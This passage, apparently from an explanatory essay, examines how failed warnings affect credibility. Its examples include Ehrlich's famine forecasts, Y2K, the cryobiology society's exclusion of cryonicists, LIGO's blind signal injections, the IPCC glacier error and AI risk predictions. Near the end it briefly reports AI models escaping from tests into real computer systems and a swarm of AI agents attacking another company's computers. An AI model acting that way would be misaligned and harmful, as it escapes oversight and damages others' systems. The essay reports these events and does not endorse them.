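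Losing a bet may not change anyone's mind, either. A few months after Ehrlich paid Simon, the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic, Hugh Ellsaesser, because 1990 had set a temperature record. Ellsaesser told the environmental writer Donella Meadows that Hansen had "lucked out" and that he had not changed his mind. Ehrlich's defenders likewise say that Simon was lucky. But Simon and Ehrlich's bet over metals became a standard story in economics textbooks, and Kiel and colleagues note that opponents of environmental regulation are especially fond of it.

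### Environmental science after Ehrlich

Environmental science did not collapse after the 1970s, which suggests that failed predictions by a famous spokesperson do not routinely ruin a field. In 1990, the year Paul Ehrlich paid Julian Simon for losing their bet on metal prices, Congress greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act, and governments were beginning to negotiate a climate treaty. Kovarik judges that *The Population Bomb* both popularised and polarised the American environmental movement. Any lasting loss of trust is hard to separate from the wider partisan quarrel over regulation.

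Ehrlich was never the field's only voice, which likely helps explain the resilience. Barry Commoner, another prominent biologist, argued publicly that the main problem was faulty technology, not population. Most work on air pollution or the ozone layer also did not use Ehrlich's reasoning about food, so a careful listener could infer little about that work from his failed predictions.

Ehrlich kept his chair at Stanford and received many awards. After he died in March 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that gave his most famous book one paragraph and put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) attacked the journal for this. Unlike cold fusion researchers, who lost their standing over a disputed experiment, Ehrlich kept his after a forecast that clearly failed. This may be because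 his colleagues valued his research on butterflies and plants and shared many of his concerns.

The false alarm did the most harm to people outside science. In the book's last chapter, Ehrlich argued that if he was wrong, people would still end up better fed and happier. But he had also urged the United States to support compulsory sterilisation in India. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised more than eight million people, sometimes withholding ration cards from those who refused. In his *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) for *Nature*, the geographer Danny Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged this campaign and China's one-child policy, and also helped to make contraception more widely available. India had promoted family planning since the 1950s, so it is uncertain how much responsibility Ehrlich bears. Even so, the episode is a serious objection to the idea that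 acting on a mistaken warning does little harm.

### The Y2K problem

The Y2K bug is the best-known case in which people dispute whether harm was averted. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so in 2000 a computer might read "00" as 1900. A program that used subtraction to work out the age of someone born in 1960 would then get minus 60. Banks, power companies and governments spent years, and by common estimates hundreds of billions of dollars, finding and correcting such code. The United Nations backed a centre to coordinate the work, and Russia and the United States cooperated to prevent false missile alerts. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

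The lack of major computer failures when the year 2000 began doesn't by itself show that experts exaggerated the danger of the Y2K bug. If the repairs were sure to work, nothing would have gone wrong whether the bug was dangerous or trivial. Many people still concluded that the experts had raised a false alarm, and some now cite Y2K as a reason to dismiss warnings about AI.

Computers that nobody had repaired are better evidence of whether the Y2K repairs were needed. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States or Britain and also had few serious problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect, because some of these countries depended less on computers and because software companies sold their corrected products worldwide. The bug also did harm where people missed it. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated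 the risk of Down's syndrome for a number of pregnant women.

Most likely, the programmers were right about the Y2K fault and much of the public alarm was wrong. By late 1999 governments were fairly confident that essential systems would work, yet some commentators were still predicting that society would break down. Those predictions were wrong when people made them, because the repairs were already largely complete.

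### Stating the odds

If forecasters lose credibility by sounding certain, they might protect it by giving probabilities. A tornado warning is a yes-or-no statement, although forecasters are much surer about some storms than others. It also has to serve people with different needs. A healthy adult who can reach a basement in a minute might sensibly go there at a 5% risk, while a hospital that would have to move fragile patients might wait for 30%. A single threshold will give the hospital too many alarms or the adult too few, but a probability lets each decide when to act.

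Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington tested whether false alarms weaken later warnings in an experiment described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. Advice with many false alarms moderately lowered compliance, but making false alarms slightly rarer brought no significant improvement. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

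Stating uncertainty therefore protected the forecaster's credibility here, but the conditions were favourable. The participants saw many forecasts and quickly learned how each one turned out, so they could see that frost occurred about 30% of the time when the forecast gave it a 30% chance. People who hear a prediction of global famine see only one result, perhaps decades later. Ehrlich might also have reached far fewer people if he had given famine a 20% chance, because his certainty was part of his appeal on television.

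Critics can also drop the qualification. *John 'Halloween' Holdren Remembered*, posted on Halloween 2026 on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to mainstream climate science, revived an old statement by Ehrlich's colleague Holdren. He had reportedly said it was "possible" that famines caused by carbon dioxide could kill as many as a billion people before 2020. The post treated this as a failed prediction, though strictly speaking a possibility that doesn't come about isn't one. But readers couldn't tell from "possible" whether Holdren meant a chance of 1% or 40%. A number would have let them judge how alarmed he was and compare his record with other people's.

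## How fields have protected their credibility

Forecasters can protect their own credibility by stating the odds, but they cannot make other people do the same. Fields embarrassed by somebody else's claims have responded in other ways. They have expelled the people who made the claims, renamed their own work, demanded stricter proof of themselves, or arranged to speak as a group. All four methods can improve a field's image, and expulsion and renaming mostly serve that purpose. A method makes the field's claims more accurate only if it also catches the mistakes of respected insiders. Gravitational-wave physicists built a method that does this, and the climate panel's reviews partly work this way.

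### Cryobiologists and cryonicists

Cryobiologists study how cold affects living things, and have long aimed to store organs for transplant. Since the 1960s they have shared their subject with cryonicists, who freeze the dead. In September 1982 the Society for Cryobiology, the field's professional body, adopted a bylaw that let its governors, by a two-thirds vote, turn away or expel anyone who practised or promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". The clause was still in the society's *Bylaws* (1995). An accompanying policy statement, reproduced in ciphergoth's *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), denied that freezing the dead was science.

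The most detailed history of the conflict, Darwin's *Cold War* (1991), comes from the losing side. Darwin calls himself one of the "generals" and warns readers to treat his account with care. He writes that relations began quite well. In 1968 Arthur Rowe, who later edited the Society's journal, advised cryonicists by telephone on how to freeze a patient. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, accepted their money for research on freezing rat hearts. Around 1970 colleagues pressed Karow and others to leave a cryonics advisory board, and Rowe became known for comparing the revival of a frozen person to turning hamburger back into a cow.

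Darwin thinks one of his talks may have hardened the Society's attitude. At its 1981 meeting, a session chairman invited him to show slides of a cryonics procedure to about fifteen people. A false rumour spread that the slides showed heads being cut off, and one cryobiologist told him that officers had worried about what would have happened if a reporter had been there. Peter Mazur, a director of the Society, later gave its lawyer several reasons for keeping "body-freezers" out. He thought their approach had no scientific validity and disliked their charging for it. He also feared that admitting them would hurt cryobiologists' careers, and he expected younger members to leave.

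In 1985 the Society's board voted ten to none, with one abstention, to keep two abstracts by cryonicists out of its journal. The work concerned cooling dogs and replacing their blood, not freezing the dead. Darwin quotes minutes in which the board gave harm to the Society as its reason, and says the researchers had agreed to leave out their affiliation and funding. James Southard, the Society's vice-president, said on television in 1989 that reviewers had found the work was not bona fide science. If Darwin quotes the minutes fairly, they contradict Southard's account, and the Society rejected the work because of who had done it.

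### What the exclusion cost

Darwin believes that cryobiologists suffered most, losing donors, political allies and bright young people whom cryonics would have drawn to the field. He also says that secret cryonicists made most of the practical progress in preserving organs. A claim about secret cryonicists is hard to check, and Darwin had every reason to make it. His own article also suggests that progress may have been slow because the problem was very hard. Britain's Medical Research Council stopped funding David Pegg's cryobiology unit in 1991 after nearly fifteen years in which, by Darwin's account, Pegg had made no significant progress towards storing organs.

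That goal has great practical value. *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year* (Phelan, 2026) reports that surgeons must transplant a heart or lung within about six hours and a kidney within about 36. Ice is the main obstacle to storing organs for longer. From the early 1980s, the cryobiologist Gregory Fahy promoted vitrification, in which protective chemicals let tissue harden into a glass without forming ice. But the chemicals can be toxic, and a large organ may crack or form ice if it warms unevenly.

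In October 2026 a University of Minnesota team reported that it had solved much of this problem for pig kidneys. The researchers filled each kidney with protective chemicals and iron oxide nanoparticles and cooled it to −150 °C. Months later, or more than a year later in one case, they used an electromagnetic field to heat the particles, which warmed the whole organ evenly. The kidneys produced urine after transplant, but the team has not yet shown that they can keep an animal alive for long, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Pig Kidneys Frozen for Months Rewarmed and Functioning* (2026).

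The work shows that organ storage could advance without the Society admitting cryonicists. But it took more than four decades after the bylaw, and nobody knows whether more money and recruits would have shortened the wait. A healthy pig's kidney is also much easier to preserve than the brain of someone who has died, so the success is only weak evidence that cryonics can work.

The bylaw does not seem to have done much for the Society's image either. Darwin writes that the public kept asking cryobiologists about cryonics. Thirty years after the vote, John Baust, a former president of the Society, was still telling the Canadian Medical Association's journal (CMAJ, 2012) that cryonics "raises false expectations" and amounted to buying a lottery ticket. Cryonics did stay small, though the cryobiologists' hostility may not be the reason. According to Muehlhauser, companies had preserved only about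 250 people by 2017.

Separation also made the claims of cryonics harder to judge. *The stakes of deathlessness*, a commentary from TORCH at Oxford, points out that outsiders struggle to assess the technical case for cryonics because it developed apart from cryobiology. David Goodstein had noticed the same thing in cold fusion, where researchers cut off from their critics stopped criticising one another. Drexler's exclusion from the American nanotechnology programme similarly removed an official study that might have found his mistakes.

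McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 American doctors for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that ideal preservation would keep enough of the brain's information for a future revival. Doctors are not cryobiologists, and those already familiar with the subject gave higher estimates, perhaps because they knew more or because believers read more about it. Still, most of the doctors evidently did not consider the idea absurd, despite four decades of official disapproval.

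The Society dropped the clause in December 2017, though Cryonics (2018), a magazine for cryonicists, noted that the governors kept their general power to expel members for misrepresenting the science. In 2018 the Society issued a new position statement, in which it left the choice to individuals, said that nobody yet knew how to revive a whole mammal after such cooling, and called the practice "an act of speculation or hope, not science". The Society can now answer questions about cryonics by describing the evidence, and it could have done the same in 1982 without refusing a paper about dogs.

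### New names

In 1984, Drew McDermott described a possible AI winter in which everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects. Some relabelling had already begun. During the 1980s promoters often presented "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to artificial intelligence, and by the end of the decade the phrase was as common in books as "artificial intelligence", according to Communications of the ACM. The new name avoided the old reputation for a while, but it acquired a bad reputation too when the products disappointed their buyers.

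Researchers protected their work on neural networks by calling it "machine learning" or "pattern recognition", and these names lasted much better. Patrick Winston of MIT left neural networks out of his AI textbook, the most widely used, although he specialised in learning and vision. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences in hers.

The names helped partly because they described tasks with measurable results. A bank can count the digits that a machine misreads on handwritten cheques without deciding whether the machine is intelligent. Pattern recognition also had its own journals and meetings, and its researchers had never promised a thinking machine. When neural networks began to win contests on such tasks by wide margins in the 2010s, their developers no longer needed to avoid the term "AI". Companies started using it again, and it came to refer mainly to methods that AI textbooks had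 once left out.

Cold fusion's new name, LENR, did not free the subject from the reputation trap that Price describes. In 2015 two senior Swedish physicists, Rickard Lundin and Hans Lidgren, proposed a mechanism for Andrea Rossi's supposed results. By their account, which Price repeats, a physics journal declined to send their paper to reviewers, and an online archive that posts unreviewed papers also refused it. The editors may have had good scientific reasons, given what later emerged about Rossi. Either way, the new name couldn't help, because the same people were making much the same claims from the same kind of evidence. Their main conference series even kept the initials ICCF, from "International Conference on Cold Fusion".

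NASA's "lattice confinement fusion" is a more interesting case because the physics was different. In experiments published in 2020, a team at the Glenn Research Center in Ohio packed deuterium into the metal erbium and fired high-energy X-rays at it. An X-ray above about 2.2 million electronvolts can split a deuterium nucleus into a proton and a neutron. The neutron then strikes another deuterium nucleus, which moves fast enough to fuse with a third. The metal holds the nuclei close together, and its electrons partly screen their electric repulsion.

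The X-rays therefore supply the energy that Fleischmann and Pons could never account for, and the team detected neutrons with the energies that fusion should produce. A leading nuclear physics journal published the results, but the team still felt obliged to explain that its work "was not cold fusion". Other scientists were willing to consider the work under its new name, but the stigma of cold fusion was still strong enough that the researchers had to keep denying the connection.

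A new name seems to shed a stigma when outsiders can see that something else has changed too, such as the method or the quality of the evidence. If nothing else has changed, renaming can mislead. A funder who has seen a method fail twice has good reason to doubt it, and a new label may hide that the third proposal uses the same method. Even an accurate new name doesn't correct any errors. McKenzie's summary of his survey refers to "preservation" and never to cryonics. If the doctors he surveyed read the same word, it may have raised their estimates without giving them any information about frozen brains.

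### Joseph Weber's detections

The founder of gravitational-wave physics was discredited, and physicists in the field could neither expel him retrospectively nor rename gravitational waves. These waves, which Albert Einstein predicted in 1916, are tiny ripples in space that spread from violent events such as collisions between stars. The founder, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland, built the first instruments to look for them. He hung up aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne, which should vibrate when a wave passed, and attached crystals that turned the vibration into an electrical signal. In 1969 he announced that two cylinders, one in Maryland and one about 1,000 kilometres away near Chicago, had vibrated at the same moment too often for chance to explain.

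The sociologist Harry Collins followed the field for more than forty years and tells this part of its history in *Gravity's Shadow* (2004). Weber became famous, and about a dozen groups built detectors of their own. Theorists were already uneasy. At the rate Weber reported, our galaxy would have been turning something like 1,000 times the mass of the Sun into gravitational waves every year. A galaxy of a trillion solar masses would then last:

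1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 billion years

The galaxy is more than ten times older than that. By 1975 none of the other groups had confirmed Weber's results, and critics had found embarrassing mistakes. He had reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and David Douglass's at the University of Rochester, without realising that their recordings used clocks four hours apart. Douglass also found an error in Weber's computer program that had created false coincidences.

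Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, suspected a subtler fault. Weber had to choose how strong a vibration must be to count, and he seemed to adjust his choices after seeing the results. Suppose that pure noise has a 5% chance of looking like a discovery at any one setting. Someone who tries twenty independent settings and reports the best has this chance of a false discovery:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Weber defended his results until he died in 2000. Collins argues that the negative experiments alone could not have settled the matter, because of a problem he calls the "experimenter's regress". Physicists needed a working detector to find out whether there were gravitational waves to detect, but they couldn't tell whether a detector worked without already knowing that. Weber could always reply that his critics had built their detectors badly. Collins thinks Garwin's forceful campaign did much to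 close the debate.

The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). He pointed out that physicists could check the detectors without knowing whether the waves existed, by giving a cylinder a small artificial push and seeing whether the software detected it. Weber's method of analysis was worse at detecting these pushes than his critics' method. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, which was possible, but he had no evidence for it. Franklin has the stronger argument about Weber's case, since the clock and program errors were serious whatever anyone believed about the waves. But Collins is right that an artificial push tests a detector only for the kind of signal the experimenter thinks of imitating.

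### Fixing the rules first

The search that Weber had helped to start continued after his failure. Rainer Weiss of MIT worked out his own design while trying to explain Weber's method to a class. His design splits a laser beam and sends it along two perpendicular arms, whose relative length changes by far less than the width of a proton when a wave passes. It became the basis of LIGO, a pair of American observatories about 3,000 kilometres apart, and of Virgo, a similar one in Italy. LIGO eventually cost the American government about $1.1 billion. Another false discovery might have ended the field, so the teams agreed on procedures that made it hard for individual scientists to fool themselves.

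Analysts first tuned their software on a small sample of the data or on data in which no real wave could appear. They then fixed the settings before looking at the rest, which prevented the kind of adjustment Garwin had criticised Weber for. A candidate also had to appear at both American sites within about ten milliseconds of each other, the longest a wave moving at the speed of light could take to pass between them.

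They still had to find out how often noise would produce such a coincidence by accident. Nobody can shield a detector from gravitational waves to measure the noise alone. The analysts instead took the recording from one site and shifted it by several seconds against the other. A real wave could no longer line up, so any remaining coincidences had to be accidents. Each new shift gave them another artificial stretch of noise. Weber had used a simple form of this method himself. One search in 2010 had only 24.9 days of data but used 200 shifts:

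24.9 days × 200 = 4,980 days, or about 13.6 years

Hayama (2011), in a talk to Japanese colleagues, put the usable total at 13.1 years. If four chance events in that time are at least as strong as the candidate, noise produces one that strong about every 3.3 years. The search team had decided in advance to count a candidate as a detection only if noise would produce one that strong no more than once in eight years, so such a candidate would not count.

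In the 1990s and early 2000s, some Italian groups who still used metal cylinders preferred to publish suggestive results and let other scientists judge them. The LIGO scientists thought a team should keep quiet until it was sure. Collins calls these open and closed "evidential cultures", and he doesn't think the closed one is always better. A field that publishes only near-certainties will make few false claims, but it may also withhold weak evidence that another laboratory could have used.

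### Big Dog

The teams also wanted to know whether their procedures could find a real wave, since rules strict enough to prevent every false discovery might also prevent true ones. They adopted a plan that Weiss (2007) presented to a joint meeting in *Blind Injection*. A few trusted members could secretly move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave. They would record what they had done in a sealed envelope, to be opened only when the analysis was finished. LIGO explains that the envelope might record one fake signal, several or none. If it always recorded at least one, everyone would have known there was something to find.

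An early test went poorly. Collins reports in *Gravity's Ghost* (2010) that the analysts noticed one fake signal from September 2007 but, after arguing about it for about eighteen months, did not think the evidence was strong enough to claim a discovery. They avoided a false claim, but they would have missed a discovery if the signal had been real.

On 16 September 2010 a much stronger signal appeared. Jonah Kanner, then a graduate student on call for automatic alerts, recalls in Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* that his phone woke him at 2:40 a.m. The team told astronomers where to point their telescopes, but the astronomers found nothing unusual. The physicists called the signal Big Dog because its source seemed to lie in the constellation Canis Major. The signal had the rising "chirp" expected from two dense objects spiralling together.

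Two searches gave different results. One, for short bursts of energy of any shape, produced the 3.3-year figure in the calculation above, so Big Dog did not qualify as a detection in that search. The other compared the data with calculated patterns for colliding stars and black holes. Noise would produce so good a match only about once in 7,000 years, or a chance of about one in 14,000 during six months of searching. The second search was more sensitive because it used specific patterns, but for the same reason it could have missed an unexpected signal.

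The analysts then spent about six months trying to prove themselves wrong. Collins, who had access to their meetings and emails, describes the arguments in *Gravity's Ghost and Big Dog* (2013). One concerned the "little dogs", accidental coincidences that appeared when the shifted data paired Big Dog's trace at one site with ordinary noise at the other. Including them made Big Dog look less significant, but removing them assumed that it was real, which the team was still trying to establish. Members also debated whether to use "evidence for" a detection in their paper's title or something firmer.

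Richard O'Shaughnessy helped lead the checks on the team's claims about the source. In *Big Dig*, he describes having to work out what the data allowed the team to say, such as whether one of the objects was a neutron star. Until then, nobody had done a realistic test of the software for estimating such properties.

In March 2011 the members met in Arcadia, California, and approved a paper announcing the discovery of a neutron star spiralling into a black hole. The managers waited until then to open the envelope and reveal that Big Dog was a fake (Fairhurst 2012, *The Big Dog “GW event”!*). Most members had suspected this, but the papers were ready to submit, as the blog post *LIGO to Collaboration Members* recounts, and the teams had shown they could get from an alert to an agreed claim.

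The test also exposed mistakes by the people who had set it. Hayama told his colleagues that they had generated the fake signal with old software, which had reversed the sign of the data at one of the detectors. A team that catches faults in its own test has some reason to trust its other checks, and excluding a disreputable outsider would not have revealed this kind of error.

### The 2015 detection

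On 14 September 2015, shortly after engineers rebuilt the LIGO detectors to make them more sensitive, automatic software flagged a strong chirp within three minutes of its arrival. The chirp had reached Louisiana about seven milliseconds before Washington State. Many members assumed it was another drill until the managers confirmed that nobody had hidden a signal. Collins follows the next five months in *Gravity's Kiss* (2017). The team kept the detectors' settings unchanged while it collected more data. It also investigated whether a hacker or a malicious insider could have planted the signal, which the earlier injections had made easier to imagine.

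From about 16 days of data, the analysts made so many shifts that they obtained the equivalent of 608,000 years of noise. Nothing in it was as strong as the chirp. Because they had searched for three classes of signal, they divided the figure by three:

608,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 203,000 years

Noise would therefore produce such an event less than once in 203,000 years. The team announced in February 2016 that it had observed two black holes merging, and this time the paper's title included the word "observation". Weiss and two colleagues shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2017.

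Other scientists could check the claim because LIGO published the data around the event. A group in Copenhagen questioned how the team had handled noise, but several independent groups reanalysed the recordings and found the same signal. In August 2017, when LIGO and Virgo detected two neutron stars merging, other instruments provided better evidence than any internal procedure can. A satellite picked up a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky 1.7 seconds later, and telescopes around the world observed the glow.

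When the 2015 signal arrived, earlier tests such as Big Dog had already given the team working software, a list of checks and some experience of arguing about what to claim. Physicists would probably have believed so clear an event without the rehearsal. But the method needs at least two detectors, a good idea of what a real signal looks like, and a supply of data in which to hide fakes. Few fields that forecast rare events have all three.

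### How the climate panel reaches a judgement

Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess what published research on climate change supports. The panel does no research of its own. Governments and scientific organisations nominate experts, and the panel picks several hundred of them to write each set of reports as volunteers. This makes it harder for one famous scientist to speak for the whole subject. The approach later influenced the International AI Safety Report.

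Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change send a first draft of each report to outside experts and a second to experts and governments. They must answer every comment, and separate review editors check that they have. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors and received about 78,000 comments. Once the reviews are finished, government delegates go through the short summary line by line. They can negotiate its wording, but the authors can reject changes that contradict the underlying chapters.

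To grade a finding, authors first judge how good the evidence is and how much the studies agree. From these they assign a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence allows, they also give a probability in fixed words. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, and "likely" at least 66%. Readers can therefore tell a well-tested result from an informed guess, which Ehrlich's television audience could not do. The process takes a lot of work, and each cycle lasts six or seven years, so parts of a report are out of date soon after it appears.

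### The Himalayan glaciers

In its 2007 volume on the effects of climate change, the panel said the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if current trends continued. This was badly wrong. Some of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick. One 200 metres thick that lost half a metre a year would take 400 years to melt. To vanish by 2035, it would have to lose about seven metres a year.

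The source cited for the date was a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article about an Indian glaciologist's forecast. No peer-reviewed study supported the date. Graham Cogley and three other glacier specialists traced its history in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (2010). They also found a 1996 report that projected a similar shrinkage of glaciers outside the polar regions by 2350, so someone may have miscopied 2350 as 2035.

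Reviewers nearly caught the mistake. The Japanese government asked how certain the statement was, and another reviewer pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the region were growing. The authors did not deal with these comments properly, and the review editors let the passage through. The fixed vocabulary made the mistake worse by giving an official grade to a number with no research behind it.

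The panel's first response did further harm. In November 2009 an Indian government report questioned the claim of rapid glacier melting, and the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the report as "voodoo science". Two months later the panel admitted the error and said its authors had failed to apply its procedures. By then the emails stolen from the University of East Anglia were in the news. The 2008 and 2010 surveys by Leiserowitz and colleagues came before and after both events, so they cannot show how much the glacier error alone reduced trust.

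The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures later in 2010. It found that the process had worked well overall but wanted stronger review editors, clearer rules on unpublished sources and a policy on conflicts of interest. It also criticised authors for expressing high confidence in statements with little evidence. The panel adopted most of the recommendations, including a formal way to correct errors. These changes protected accuracy as well as the panel's image, because they changed how authors must handle doubtful claims. The Dutch environmental assessment agency checked the regional chapters and found other mistakes, but none that undermined the main conclusions.

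### Whether consensus understates extreme risks

The glacier passage exaggerated a danger, but some of the panel's critics worry more that it understates dangers. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that a panel that must reach consensus tends to leave out possibilities its members dispute, even the most damaging ones. Their main example was the panel's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the report's authors did not think the models could estimate it. They disclosed the omission in the report, but many readers remembered only the figures.

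In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier projections with what had happened since and concluded that climate scientists had more often been too cautious than too alarming. They suggested that this is because researchers learn to value restraint and fear for their reputations if they sound dramatic. If they are right, the uproar over the glaciers may have made authors even more careful about alarming claims than about reassuring ones.

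The panel's defenders can reply that an assessment should not present every frightening possibility as though the evidence supported it, and that the glacier error shows what happens when one gets in unchecked. Readers also misunderstand the ranges. A "likely" range may leave out as much as a third of the probability. If that third is split evenly between the two sides, there is about a one in six chance that the result will be above the top of the range. Anyone who treats the top figure as the worst case misreads the range.

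That reply is only partly satisfactory, since a body that knows its readers make this mistake can do something about it, as the panel had by 2021. It projected a likely sea level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, because nobody understands the ice sheets well enough. A town that is planning a car park by the beach can reasonably work from the likely range, but engineers choosing the site of a nuclear power station also need the higher figure.

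## AI risk warnings and the backlash of 2026

The climate panel lets hundreds of scientists speak together, but most people hear about AI risk from company heads, departing employees and a few famous scientists. Several of them have made predictions with specific dates, and so have sceptics. In September 2026 a researcher's resignation made the warnings a leading subject of American politics, and within a week the president was calling the danger a hoax.

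### A record of predictions

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that neural networks would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been thinking only of reading images and had been wrong about the timing. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so a program that read scans perfectly would not replace them.

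Hinton has also been wrong in the other direction. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that when Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, he said he had thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner.

The best-known sceptic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, has a mixed record too. He has founded AI companies and has long favoured combining neural networks with symbolic rules, so he has an interest in the dominant approach having limits. In March 2022 he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later, and a much stronger model, GPT-4, four months after that. Marcus was right that such systems would continue to produce made-up facts, but they also improved quickly.

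In the summer of 2025 Marcus wrote that forecasts of human-level AI within two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test", in a passage he later reprinted in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. The passage lists the faults of language models, the programs behind chatbots, and says that expecting solutions to all of them in 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". Those three years don't end until the summer of 2028, but some of his other claims already look wrong. Marcus was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models acted without human intervention, and he saw no evidence that they could outcompete scientists at anything but menial work. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. By the end of the year AI systems had also proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

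People who sell AI have made their own mistakes. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected a world within three to six months "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and thought that AI might write essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic sells coding tools, so the forecast was also good advertising. Six months later most of the world's programmers were still writing much of their own code. Amodei then said that the forecast had come true for many teams at Anthropic, but most listeners had understood it more broadly. By autumn 2026 AI did write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he was right about the direction but too early for the industry as a whole.

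The most detailed warning was *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems become better than any human programmer in March 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year, and in one of its two endings they kill almost everyone. Those dates are still ahead. Kokotajlo's own central estimate was already later than 2027, and in November 2025 he moved it to around 2030. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to a set of late-2025 interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, reports that most of them had also lengthened their estimates slightly. Forecasters ought to revise in public, but each revision makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a forecast has failed.

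Opponents of the AI risk warnings declared victory too soon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said GPT-5 felt "like a PhD-level expert", but many users were disappointed when the company released it in August 2025. David Sacks, an investor who had become President Trump's AI adviser, announced that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts that his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong". One disappointing product could not prove that, and ten months later the same administration was asking companies for up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

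These famous predictions are not a fair sample, because people remember the boldest claims. But they cast doubt on the writer Casey Mock's claim, which Marcus quotes with approval, that the forecasts of people worried about AI have been wrong "nearly without exception". Sceptics and salesmen have also been wrong, and several of the worst errors underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

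Public concern was already growing in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other, that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he denied his fears were a "marketing stunt". He thought the companies' safety research was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not accuse either of faking it, as Stanciuc (2026) points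 out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said his colleagues could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other safety researchers at the company also backed Coxon's account. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton told the BBC Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

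The figure is a personal judgement, and waiting will do little to test it. Suppose that a listener thinks Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0% are equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the listener's confidence in Hubinger becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

It has fallen by only three percentage points. An estimate like Hubinger's exasperates critics partly because, unlike Hinton's forecast about radiologists, it can hardly be proved wrong in public. Anyone who wants to check it before events settle the matter has to look at the reasoning behind it and at how models behave in tests.

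Coxon was an unlikely spokesperson because AI risk researchers had not chosen him and he worked in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a very large body of data. Yet his posts got more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, got 6.1 million when he resigned with a very similar complaint in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma got about 1 million when he resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026.

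Lichtenberg gives two explanations for the difference. Americans had turned against the industry in the meantime, mainly over data centres, and by September polls found more than 70% opposed to having one built nearby. The posts may also have set off what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or wrong.

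The first political reactions were sympathetic. Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Independent senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

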